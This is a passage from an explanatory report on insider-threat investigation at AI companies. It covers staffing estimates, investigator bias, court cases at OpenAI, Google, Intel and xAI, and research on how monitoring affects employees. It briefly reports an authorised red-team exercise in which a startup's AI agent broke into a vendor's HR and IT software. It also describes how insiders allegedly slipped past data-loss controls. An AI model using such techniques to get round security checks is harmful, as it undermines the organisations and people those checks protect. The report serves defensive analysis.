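Failing to find an innocent explanation doesn't prove guilt. People forget why they opened a file three weeks ago, and many requests for help are made in person and leave no written record.

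### How many investigators this takes

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees limits itself to ten alerts per working day, or about 2,500 a year. The times and proportions below are assumptions, which a company should replace with its own figures after a few months.

| Work | Cases a year | Time per case | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 2,500 | 20 minutes | 833 |
| Decision to reveal the name | 500 | 15 minutes | 125 |
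| Check for innocent explanations | 500 | 3 hours | 1,500 |
| Formal inquiry | 25 | 60 hours | 1,500 |

The total is about 3,960 hours. If each person has 1,500 hours a year for casework after meetings, training and holidays, the company needs two or three people. With 50 alerts a day and the same proportions, it would need about 13. If analysts asked for the name at the first review in half of the cases instead of a fifth, and the number of formal inquiries stayed the same, the company would need more than four people. Analysts would also see the names of 750 more employees each year, or fewer if some employees had repeated alerts.

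In the earlier example with a budget of ten alerts a day, about 11 of the year's alerts were correct. Even if each of those 11 led to a separate formal inquiry, the other 14 of the 25 inquiries would concern innocent people. If a company with similar numbers finds guilt in nearly every inquiry, it should worry about how it reaches its findings.

Hiring in this field has grown quickly. Ma reports Revelio Labs counts in which Anthropic's yearly counterintelligence hires have more than tripled since 2024. The counts don't show how many people handle alerts about staff. Huxiu distinguishes Anthropic's internal investigators from its threat intelligence engineers, who track outside hacking groups, and the counts may well include both.

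The companies also seem to want more experience. According to Huxiu, OpenAI advertised in early 2024 for an investigator with at least three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000 a year. Its recent advertisement for a senior investigator asks for at least eight years and a US security clearance, with base pay of about $230,000 to $500,000. The second job is more senior, so the comparison exaggerates any rise in pay. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk-management firm, told Reuters that there are too few people with relevant experience to meet demand.

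The shortage gives companies a reason to automate. OpenAI has advertised for a security engineer to automate insider-threat detection and investigation "end-to-end". Automating enrichment is sensible because it spares people dull searches and lets software clear staff before anyone learns their names. People should still decide whether to reveal a name or make a finding, because they can explain the decision to the employee and take responsibility for it.

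### How inquiries go wrong

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to read unclear evidence the same way. Dror, Charlton and Péron tested it on five experienced fingerprint examiners in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). They showed each examiner a pair of prints the examiner had judged a match years earlier, but said it came from a famous case of mistaken identity. Four of the five changed their judgment. The sample is tiny, but comparing fingerprints is a narrower task than deciding why an engineer was reading files at midnight, so analysts who review alerts may be at least as easy to influence.

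An anomaly score is this kind of suggestion. To counter it, the analyst can write down, before searching, what evidence would clear the person, or give the log entries to a colleague who hasn't seen the score. The colleague's review is especially useful where one person does most of the work, including the documentation, as in the job described in the copy of Anthropic's advertisement on My Sponsored Job.

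If an investigator asks a language model for signs that an employee planned a theft, the model will probably find some, since a year of anyone's messages contains a few odd remarks. The investigator should also ask for the most plausible innocent explanation of the same records, and keep both prompts and both answers in the case file.

A search can expand beyond what was approved. An analyst with permission to examine one night of an engineer's file access could also read a year of his email and discover that he has applied for a job at a competitor. The application may then look like a motive, although many engineers apply for other jobs. The case system can prevent this by limiting searches to the accounts, dates and sources listed in the written approval. An investigator who needs more should request further approval and give a new reason.

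It is harder to keep an alert separate from a finding when the evidence comes from outside company systems. Citing foreign media, Huxiu reports that OpenAI's security team opened the personal phones of the three safety researchers it later dismissed, and found Signal chats with an outside safety researcher. Signal had deleted the messages, and the researchers deny leaking. Huxiu doesn't say whether the researchers agreed to the search, and without their consent it would have been far more intrusive. A chat with deleted messages shows that two people talked, but not what they talked about. A suspicious investigator may see the deletion as concealment, though many people who work in security routinely set their messages to disappear.

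Huxiu reports that the chief security officer of Verkada, a security company, recommends that firms involved in national security examine applicants' finances, social contacts and social media, use lie detectors where necessary, and keep checking staff finances after hiring. Regular financial checks might reveal that someone is vulnerable to bribery, but they would also give investigators records of debts that could look like motives in any later case.

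**Managers may want the data for other purposes.** Goran's file shows that he started work at 11:00 on Thursday, which has nothing to do with theft but might interest his manager. OpenAI's advertisement says its engineers supply technical evidence to HR and legal teams, and most companies will need a similar arrangement for real misconduct. HR should receive the finding and the evidence behind it, but not the rest of the activity log.

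A manager could also ask the security team to investigate an employee they want to dismiss. With a loose alert threshold, most staff would have a false alert within a year, so the manager would usually find something. The team should refuse requests that don't describe a specific security concern, and keep a record of those it refuses. HR may need to look into a manager who makes several such requests.

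### Correcting a false accusation

The UK Post Office scandal shows how badly an employer can go wrong by trusting its own records. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, relying on data from an accounting system called Horizon. In 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, had been able to change branch accounts remotely. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of the convictions. Horizon wasn't built to detect thieves, but the accused, like an employee with an alert against them, couldn't check the system that had produced the evidence.

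An employee who faces a formal inquiry should therefore learn what the allegation is and see the log entries that support it, with other people's details removed. They need time to respond and someone to help them, ideally someone who understands the logs. The investigator should also check whether the same software has produced similar alerts about other people. Many of the branch managers thought they were the only ones with unexplained shortfalls, which made each case look much stronger than it was.

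Any appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision and whom the employee hasn't criticized. Aschenbrenner had warned OpenAI's board that the company's security was inadequate, and he considers his dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI has said his concerns didn't lead to it. An independent appeal might not have changed the result, but it would have made either account easier to believe.

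In the European Union, employees can generally see and correct the data an employer holds about them, while in most US states a private employer can dismiss someone without proving misconduct.

When an inquiry clears someone, the company should tell them in writing, restore their access and correct anything it told their colleagues. It should also mark the alert as false so that it doesn't raise the person's risk score later. If the company keeps dismissed alerts to help detect gradual theft, it should record why it dismissed each one, give each an expiry date, and show them to analysts only when a new alert concerns the same person.

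It is less clear whether to notify people whose names an analyst saw but who never faced an inquiry. Notice would give them a chance to correct mistakes. But in the staffing example there would be 475 such cases a year, and the notices would alarm honest staff and help a thief learn what triggers an alert. A reasonable compromise is to notify everyone who faces a formal inquiry, and to publish how many names analysts reveal each year and how many of those cases they close.

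Case files also need better protection than ordinary HR records. Huxiu reports that Cathedral, a security startup in an Anthropic program for finding vulnerabilities, attacked the outside HR, customer-management and IT software that Anthropic uses. Its AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries and Slack messages in under 12 hours. Anthropic said the attack involved only "limited" systems, and not model weights or code. If a company keeps case files in similar software, an intruder could publish an accusation before the employee can answer it.

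## How insiders at technology companies were caught or missed

Most investigations of employees stay private. When one reaches court, the filings can show which controls the company had and what first raised suspicion about the employee. The four cases below come from OpenAI, Google, Intel and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Only the Google engineer has been tried and convicted, and the other three accounts rest on allegations by prosecutors or the employer.

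### OpenAI: a recorder behind a television

The public account of the case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, starts with staff finding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice says they found it on about September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. It is unclear whether the staff were searching for bugs or found it by chance. Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of illegally intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

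OpenAI had cameras in its offices, but none in that room when the device was installed. According to the FBI's affidavit, as recounted in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), footage showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including for four hours on September 28. Only executives and their assistants could book the room. By October 5 the room had a camera, which filmed him looking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board.

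Some reports get the sequence wrong, including KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), where a photo caption says the October 5 footage shows the alleged spy planting the recorder. Staff had found the recorder five days earlier. The earlier footage probably seemed unremarkable until they found it, since engineers routinely walk past conference rooms.

Alfozan's questions to an internal AI assistant may have been an earlier warning. According to the affidavit, about six weeks before he allegedly worked on the recorder, he asked the assistant which rooms held six or more people, where important meetings took place and where external partners usually met. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi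 ministers. Gioino asked OpenAI whether it had known about the prompts before it found the recorder, but had received no answer when the article appeared.

These questions look much more suspicious now than they would have in August. If 5,000 staff each send an internal assistant 100 prompts a day, and one prompt in 1,000 concerns meeting rooms or executives' travel, analysts would have 500 such prompts to read every day. Questions about both subjects from an engineer who arranges neither would be far rarer, but someone would have had to think of searching for that combination in advance.

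OpenAI has said that its models helped to identify Alfozan. How much they contributed is unclear, because the affidavit relies mostly on camera footage and account records. A model could have searched those records once staff had found the recorder. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used its reported leak-tracing tool in this case.

The allegations against him have grown since his arrest. At first, nobody could recover or decrypt any files on the recorder's memory card, so it might have captured nothing. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) says they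 also found AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. If prosecutors are right, the recording went on for weeks before anyone noticed.

Prosecutors also allege that the OpenAI employee uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). It is unclear whether OpenAI's software logged or blocked the uploads, and the software would not have recorded the photographs. In a separate case, the Department of Justice alleges that a couple who worked in Silicon Valley spent several months photographing hundreds of screens that showed confidential information from Google and another company.

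Alfozan's lawyers deny that he was a spy. In a November motion, they said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete. They say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that he was days from leaving the country. His lawyers say he bought his plane tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, to spend his paternity leave abroad (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*).

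Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail in October but agreed on November 24 to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. On November 25, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3. Jury selection is due to start on January 20.

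Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) notes that the complaint doesn't allege spying, and quotes prosecutors as arguing that the recording was criminal whether the engineer meant to help himself, a foreign government or both.

### Google: 19 months from the first upload to discovery

Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in about May 2022. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, which summarizes trial evidence, reports that he continued until April 2023 and took more than 2,000 pages. The department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* reports more than 1,000 files and uploads continuing until May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of the chips work together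 as a supercomputer.

According to the Department of Justice's original indictment of Ding, Google had guards, badge readers, cameras at most building entrances and a DLP system that monitored and logged certain transfers. Ding avoided immediate detection partly by changing the form of the material before uploading it, according to the indictment.

The volume and destination of the uploads may also have helped him avoid detection. A thousand files over a year is about four per working day, too few to stand out in a simple count, although he may have uploaded them in bursts. The files went to Google's own cloud service, which would have looked more ordinary than an unfamiliar server. He also had legitimate access to Google's AI secrets, and prosecutors said he abused it.

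Accounts differ on what exposed the former Google engineer charged with stealing the company's AI secrets. NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets* says Google became alarmed after he uploaded more files in December 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* says the discovery began later that month, when Google learned he had presented himself as the chief executive of another company, Zhisuan, at an investor conference in Beijing.

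According to the original indictment, Google detected Ding's December uploads but initially missed the earlier ones. When Google questioned him, he said he wanted evidence of the work he had done there, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any company information he had kept. After Google heard about the conference, it locked him out of the network, searched his past activity and found the earlier files.

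A control raised an alarm about 19 months after the first upload, but the first inquiry covered only the files that had triggered it. Before accepting an explanation for a confirmed unauthorized upload, a company should search its logs, as far back as they go, for similar transfers by the same person. The search doesn't need to include messages or email.

Google's search also worked only because the company still had its records from 2022 and the spring of 2023, which a 90-day retention limit would have deleted.

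Badge records placed Ding at his US office on December 4, 6 and 8, when he was in China. Google's camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge, and the colleague said Ding had asked for this. If Ding was also logging in from China on those days, software that compared badge scans with login locations could have detected the conflict without anyone watching the footage.

Google was using Facade throughout this period. The indictment doesn't say whether Facade scored Ding's activity or what happened to any alert, so his case can't show whether Facade works.

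A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria reasoned the evidence couldn't prove Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing.

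*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced the engineer on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. It reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000.

According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, it took more than a year and a half to come to light at one of the world's best-equipped technology companies. That is worrying for a security team, because a more organized thief might have avoided appearing on stage in Beijing and been harder to catch.

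### Intel: one transfer blocked, a later one not

Intel sued Jinfeng Luo, a former software engineer, in 2025, alleging that he copied company files after Intel told him his job would end on July 31. According to the complaint, he tried to copy a file from his work laptop to an external drive on July 23, but Intel's software blocked the transfer. Five days later, he allegedly connected a different kind of storage device and copied nearly 18,000 files, some marked "Top Secret". Intel says it investigated and spent almost three months trying to reach him before suing for $250,000 and the return of the files.

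Intel's rule probably covered the first device but not the second, though the company hasn't explained the difference in detail. Blocking every device except those on an approved list avoids this problem, just as a list of approved destinations does on a network.

A blocked copy can also serve as a warning to the company. Luo had eight days left at Intel, and the alleged attempts were five days apart. In between, someone could have called him or reduced his access. Even if he had a good explanation, such as wanting family photographs from his laptop, he would have learned from the call that someone had noticed, which might have put him off a second attempt.

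The work is manageable in a normal year. If a company of 5,000 loses 10 percent of its staff annually, and 5 percent of those 500 people run into a block in their last month, the security team has 25 cases to follow up. But Intel was cutting thousands of jobs that summer. If 5,000 people left within a few weeks, the same rate would produce 250 cases, many involving people already upset with the company. It would probably be easier to block copying to external devices for everyone who has received notice, and let them request the personal files they need.

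### xAI: a log review after the engineer had left

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in August 2025. Its complaint alleges that he copied confidential material about Grok from his work laptop to a personal system on July 25, after selling about $7 million in company stock and accepting a job at OpenAI. He resigned on July 28. xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software that was meant to stop data from leaving.

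That was 17 days after the alleged transfer and two weeks after he resigned. The software recorded the event but didn't prevent it, and nobody seems to have read the record until the review. If xAI had checked the logs the day he resigned, it could have found the transfer within three days of it happening, while he was presumably still easy to reach. The files would already have been gone, but xAI would have had two more weeks to recover them.

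xAI also alleges that Li deleted his browser history and some system logs and renamed files. The records from the security software survived, which is a good practical argument for sending logs off an employee's machine immediately. According to the complaint, he then admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken files. An employer's description of an admission is weaker evidence than the document itself, and weaker still than a court's finding.

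In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was meant to prevent possible harm while the case continued, and didn't decide who was right. In February 2026 Lin dismissed xAI's separate complaint accusing OpenAI of poaching staff to get trade secrets, but she let xAI file a revised version. Even if Li took the files, that wouldn't prove OpenAI had asked for or received them.

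### The four cases side by side

| | OpenAI, Alfozan (alleged) | Google, Ding (convicted of theft) | Intel, Luo (alleged) | xAI, Li (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person took | Recordings of meetings, uploaded files and photographs | More than 1,000 files on AI chips and software | Nearly 18,000 files | Confidential files about Grok |
| Known controls | Restricted room, office cameras, records of AI prompts | Badges, cameras, DLP that logged some transfers | Software that blocked copying to a drive | Software that logged outgoing data |
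| What the controls did | Footage helped identify him after staff found the recorder | Detected new uploads in December 2023, and older logs revealed the rest | Blocked the first attempt but not the second | Recorded the transfer but did not stop it |
| What first exposed the person | An object in a conference room | New uploads, then news of a conference talk | Apparently Intel's record of the transfer | A routine log review |
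| Time from first known taking to discovery | About four weeks, if he was recording from early September | About 19 months | Not clear from the public account | 17 days |

None of these accounts attributes the first suspicion to an anomaly score. That is weak evidence against the usefulness of such scores, since companies have good reasons not to disclose how they detect people, and "Google detected the uploads" could describe almost any method. The accounts do suggest that ordinary records are worth keeping even when nobody reads them at the time.

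### Thefts that never become cases

The public cases are a poor sample of insiders because undiscovered thefts never lead to lawsuits, and many discovered ones probably end with the employee being quietly fired. A detection rate calculated from these cases would be misleading.

These cases probably overrepresent people who are changing jobs. Luo and Li were both leaving when they allegedly copied files, and Google discovered most of Ding's uploads only during his last weeks there. Apple's July 2026 lawsuit over hardware secrets also concerns people who moved to OpenAI. Apple alleges that one of them found he could access the company's network storage and downloaded dozens of confidential files (Fortune, 2026).

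Some thieves wait until they leave, but companies also check leavers more closely. Suppose 20 people steal as they leave and another 20 steal and stay. If the company catches half of the first group and a tenth of the second, it will know of 12 thieves, 10 of whom were leaving. A manager who saw only those cases would conclude that five in six thieves are leavers, when the true share is half. The company might then check leavers even more closely, which would make the next set of cases more lopsided.

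Checks on employees who leave can also flag people who did nothing wrong. Sources told The Information that many former Apple employees had confidential files because company policy let them keep access to documents shared with them while they worked there. A search for former staff with company files would have flagged all of them.

Discovery times have a similar bias, so the average for known cases is probably too short. The 17 days at xAI and 19 months at Google are from thefts that were discovered. A theft that began in 2022 and is still unnoticed has already gone undetected for longer than either, but it can't be included in the average until someone finds it.

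A company can look for some of the thefts it has missed by examining the past transfers of a random sample of staff who have never set off an alert. A small sample gives little reassurance. If the company examines 100 people thoroughly and finds nothing, as many as 3 percent of staff could still plausibly be thieves, or about 150 people in a company of 5,000.

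## What monitoring does to trust, stress and performance

Nearly everyone a company monitors is honest, so any harm from monitoring falls mostly on people who would never steal anything. Researchers have studied this harm since the 1980s, mostly in call centers and laboratories, and mostly with systems that measure output. Their results are a reasonable guide to the kinds of harm to expect at an AI company, but a poor guide to how severe that harm would be.

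### Average effects in two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), a preliminary version, covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. The version published in 2022 covered 94 samples and 23,461 people, and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from 63 studies.

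The table shows the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, with the number of samples in brackets. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues (2020 version) | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (21) | 0.11 (34) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (11) | −0.10 (16) |
| Performance | 0.05 (37) | −0.01 (32) |
| Misconduct | Not reported separately | 0.09 (11) |

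Both reviews found more stress among monitored people and no clear effect on overall performance. Only Siegel and colleagues found a reliable decline in job satisfaction. The reviews' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be, because the two teams searched much of the same literature and must have counted many of the same studies.

These are small effects. A correlation of 0.1 means that monitoring accounts for 1 percent of the variation in stress between people (0.1 squared). If a company monitored half its staff, a randomly chosen monitored employee would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if monitoring made no difference. With a correlation of 0.19, the figure would be 61 percent. Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects can still do serious harm, because people may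 be monitored for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but people might also get used to being monitored, and Ravid and colleagues list this as an unanswered question.

Results also vary widely between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and misconduct averages 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.16 between studies. If these correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less misconduct in about 29 percent of settings, and a company can't tell from the average whether it is one of them.

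It is also unclear how much of the misconduct is caused by monitoring. Ten of the 11 samples came from field studies, most of which compare people whom employers had chosen to monitor with people they hadn't. Employers with a lot of rule-breaking have good reason to install monitoring, so the two would be correlated even if monitoring caused no misconduct.

The stress results have a similar problem. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies underestimate the effect, since a student making paper airplanes for an afternoon has no job to lose. But employers tend to monitor jobs that are stressful anyway, such as answering complaints by phone, which would make field studies overestimate the effect.

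### Why monitored people might break more rules

The management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues tested one explanation, that people who feel watched leave it to the watcher to decide what is right. They first surveyed more than 100 US employees and found more rule-breaking among those whose employers monitored them. They then ran an experiment in which 200 US employees did a series of tasks (Mellor, 2022, in Fortune). Those who knew they were under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat.

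According to a summary that EQ Consultants reposted, monitoring reduced people's sense of responsibility for their actions, which made them more likely to act against their own moral standards. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly. Siegel and colleagues' average already includes Thiel's work, so the two findings aren't independent evidence.

In a field experiment, however, a telemarketing company made its monitoring seem weaker by reporting fewer bad calls to its employees than it had found. Cheating rose, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, but a substantial number of employees did not cheat more when they thought they could. The researchers then surveyed callers about their attitude to the company and received 156 responses. How callers reacted to the seemingly weaker monitoring was related to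 how well they thought the company treated them.

These results are compatible because monitoring can discourage people who would otherwise cheat while irritating those who wouldn't, and the average effect depends on how many of each a workplace has. An AI company presumably has very few potential thieves, so it has less to gain from deterrence than a telemarketing company does, unless a single theft is expensive enough to make up for their rarity.

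*Cleaning House*, the restaurant study by Pierce, Snow and McAfee, is the best evidence that monitoring for theft can benefit a business. The owners introduced monitoring software at different times, mostly according to the vendor's schedule, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those that didn't yet. In a working-paper version, recorded theft fell by about $23 a week per restaurant (22 percent), and revenue rose by about $3,000 a week (7 percent). The gains hadn't faded after three months.

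Revenue rose by far more than the drop in theft that the software recorded. One explanation is that waiters who stopped stealing made up the lost income by selling more drinks and earning more tips. An engineer who decides against copying training code has no similar reason to write better code, so an AI company shouldn't expect monitoring to improve performance in the same way.

Still, the restaurant software resembles good security monitoring in several ways. It searched sales records for six specific kinds of theft and did not monitor the rest of the waiters' day. Its designers accepted that it would miss many thefts because they wanted to avoid falsely accusing employees. Few managers fired the people it identified, and most either mentioned the software to staff or announced it.

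Cameras can have a much worse effect on trust. Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye* describes how the US airport screening agency installed closed-circuit television after more than 7,000 complaints about missing property in 2009. Michel Anteby, who studied the screeners, found that honest ones resented the cameras and tried to stay out of view, and that managers took this as a reason to watch them more closely. A security team could make the same mistake if it treats every attempt to avoid monitoring as a sign of guilt.

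### Algorithms compared with human observers

Language models now read employee activity that no person had time to read before. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments on whether people react differently to being watched by software than by a person.

In the first study, 107 people recalled one time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomy under AI (2.8 versus 3.3 on a seven-point scale) and a stronger wish to resist, for instance by avoiding the monitoring or gaming it.

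The next two experiments measured behavior. Students on a video call had to think of ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" watched. The feed was just another account on the call. After three minutes, the observer told all the students that they weren't producing enough ideas, regardless of their performance. Each student then worked alone for five minutes.

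| Experiment | Observer | Students | Ideas per student | Criticized the monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | "AI" | 81 | 6.1 | 31% |
| Second | Person | 76 | 8.4 | 7% |
| Third | "AI" | 60 | 6.2 | 12% |
| Third | Person | 57 | 7.7 | 0% |

The third experiment is the better test, because both observers stayed on the call throughout and sent their message in writing. Students monitored by the supposed AI still came up with 20 percent fewer ideas. They also felt less autonomy, but this didn't explain the drop in ideas, so the cause is unknown.

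This result is worrying for an AI company because thinking of ideas is closer to research than answering phones is. But the experiments had no unobserved group, so although they show that software was worse than a human observer, they don't show whether either was worse than no observer. The observer also interrupted to criticize the students. Security software that silently records file access might not have the same effect, at least until it produces an alert.

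In the fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales. Schlund and Zitek told them that either a person or an algorithm would analyze some of their calls, and that the purpose was either to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their own development. The table shows how strongly they intended to quit, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Purpose | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 5.20 | 4.92 |
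| Feedback for development | 4.34 | 4.55 |

The purpose of the monitoring mattered much more than whether an algorithm or a person did it. When an algorithm did the monitoring, changing the purpose lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points. Replacing the algorithm with a person lowered it by only 0.28 points, which could be due to chance. Participants were also responding to an imagined job, so their answers may overstate how readily they would quit a real one.

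The argument that language models protect privacy because fewer colleagues read private messages may therefore not persuade monitored staff. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people feel more constrained by software than by human monitors because they expect it to misread what they do, though the experiments didn't measure this. If they are right, the company can help by telling staff that a person reviews every alert and asks them for an explanation before anyone reaches a finding, provided this is true.

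### What makes the effects better or worse

Several features of a monitoring system seem to change how people react to it, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Feature | What studies found | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Less intention to quit when the purpose was development | Experiment with 814 people and an imagined job |
| Intrusiveness | Worse attitudes (−0.17) and performance (−0.22) with more intrusive monitoring | Experiments and surveys combined, with only six samples on performance |
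| Openness | Better attitudes (0.24) when employers explained the monitoring | Experiments and surveys combined, with too few to judge stress |
| Control over the monitoring | Better attitudes (0.24) and a greater sense of fairness (0.26) | Experiments and surveys combined |
| Feedback from the system | Lower satisfaction (−0.31) and more stress (0.27) | Two and four samples, nearly all from workplaces |
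| Fair treatment in general | Less extra rule-breaking under monitoring | Mostly employees' own ratings of their employer |

The figures for intrusiveness, openness and control come from Ravid and colleagues, and those for feedback come from Siegel and colleagues. Only the first row comes from a single clean experiment. In the other rows, some of the causation could run the other way, since people who like their employer may describe its monitoring as open and fair.

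**Purpose** is harder to identify in security monitoring than the experiment suggests. Ravid and colleagues put monitoring to prevent losses in the same category as monitoring to judge performance. Staff monitored for these purposes had worse attitudes than unmonitored staff (correlation −0.20). They put monitoring to protect people or the organization from harm in a separate category, where the correlation was slightly positive (0.05) but came from only three samples. Software that looks for stolen model weights could fit either category. How staff see it probably depends on whether the company talks about foreign intelligence services or untrustworthy employees.

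Monitoring employees without giving a reason seems to be a mistake, but the evidence is mixed. In Ravid and colleagues' data, monitoring for protection or administration was associated with better performance on people's main tasks (0.20), while unexplained monitoring wasn't (−0.05). Siegel and colleagues compared unexplained monitoring with monitoring for performance and found no differences large enough to interpret.

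A security team also can't honestly claim that its monitoring helps staff develop, but it can promise that managers won't use the data to judge anyone's work. Schlund and Zitek's experiment didn't test that promise, though it seems likely to help, since evaluation was what people disliked. Managers could easily break it, and staff who found their login times in a performance review would have little reason to believe later promises.

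Intrusiveness is the feature of monitoring that a company can change most easily. Ravid and colleagues count monitoring as more intrusive if it covers more kinds of activity, singles out individuals instead of groups, or leaves people less control. They rank personal thoughts and feelings, including the contents of private email, as the most sensitive target, followed by a person's body or location, and then work tasks. By that ranking, logging who opened the model weights is among the least intrusive kinds of monitoring, and using a language model to look for resentment in chat messages is among the most intrusive.

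**Control** can conflict with security. Employees feel better about monitoring they can pause, but a thief could pause it too. A company can offer control where a thief would gain little from it, such as by providing a separate, unmonitored network for personal phones. It could also let elected staff help decide how long to keep chat messages and who may search them. Ravid and colleagues' figure of 0.24 may not apply to this kind of say in the rules, because they measured control over methods and timing.

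**Feedback** did surprisingly badly, given that managers usually regard it as helpful. Siegel and colleagues suggest that much of the feedback from these systems is too dull to be useful, such as how much work someone has already done. Feedback also reminds people that the system is there. A DLP warning on an email is also feedback, and a company that shows each engineer five a day should expect some of the same irritation, particularly if most are wrong.

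### Tracking software at xAI and keystrokes at Meta

In July 2025 xAI told its tutors, the staff who train its chatbot Grok, to install a tracking program called Hubstaff on their computers. Hubstaff can record the websites and applications a person uses and take screenshots, and many tutors worked on their own computers. Business Insider reported that employees objected in the company's Slack and that at least one said they would resign. After Business Insider asked xAI about the requirement, the company let people who had requested a work laptop wait until it arrived before installing Hubstaff.

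The demand had most of the features that research associates with bad reactions. It was mainly about productivity, the tracking was broad, and staff had little say. Putting the program on personal computers made it worse, and a company that wants to monitor its staff should at least buy them work laptops first. Tutors label data and rate answers, often for hourly pay, so their reaction may differ from that of the researchers who build the models.

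Meta's program covered a wider range of staff and had a different purpose. In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to teach its AI models how people use computers. Meta said the data was "not used for any other purpose". More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool, according to Toohey (2026), *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*.

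In early June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. In *'We have heard your concerns'*, Hale (2026) thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request for a permanent exemption. Half-hour pauses would defeat the purpose of a security system, but Meta gave up little by allowing them here, because a model can learn from other employees' recordings instead.

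Meta paused the program less than three weeks later, on about June 22, after sensitive data it had collected became visible to the whole company, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026). TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) also links the pause to the exposed data. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the program as suspended and gave both the protests and the leak as reasons.

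The petition is a poor measure of how many employees objected. If Meta had about 75,000 employees, 1,500 signatures would be 2 percent. Some people who objected won't have wanted to sign a list their employer could read, and some who signed may have cared only a little. But the petition shows that staff at a large AI company will organize against monitoring even when the employer says it won't use the data to judge them.

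The leak probably damaged trust more than the recording did. Staff had to rely on Meta's word about who would see the data, and within about two months their colleagues could see it. Security teams at other companies will now have to persuade people who remember this, and not collecting keystrokes will reassure them more than a promise to keep the data safe.

### From call centers to AI researchers

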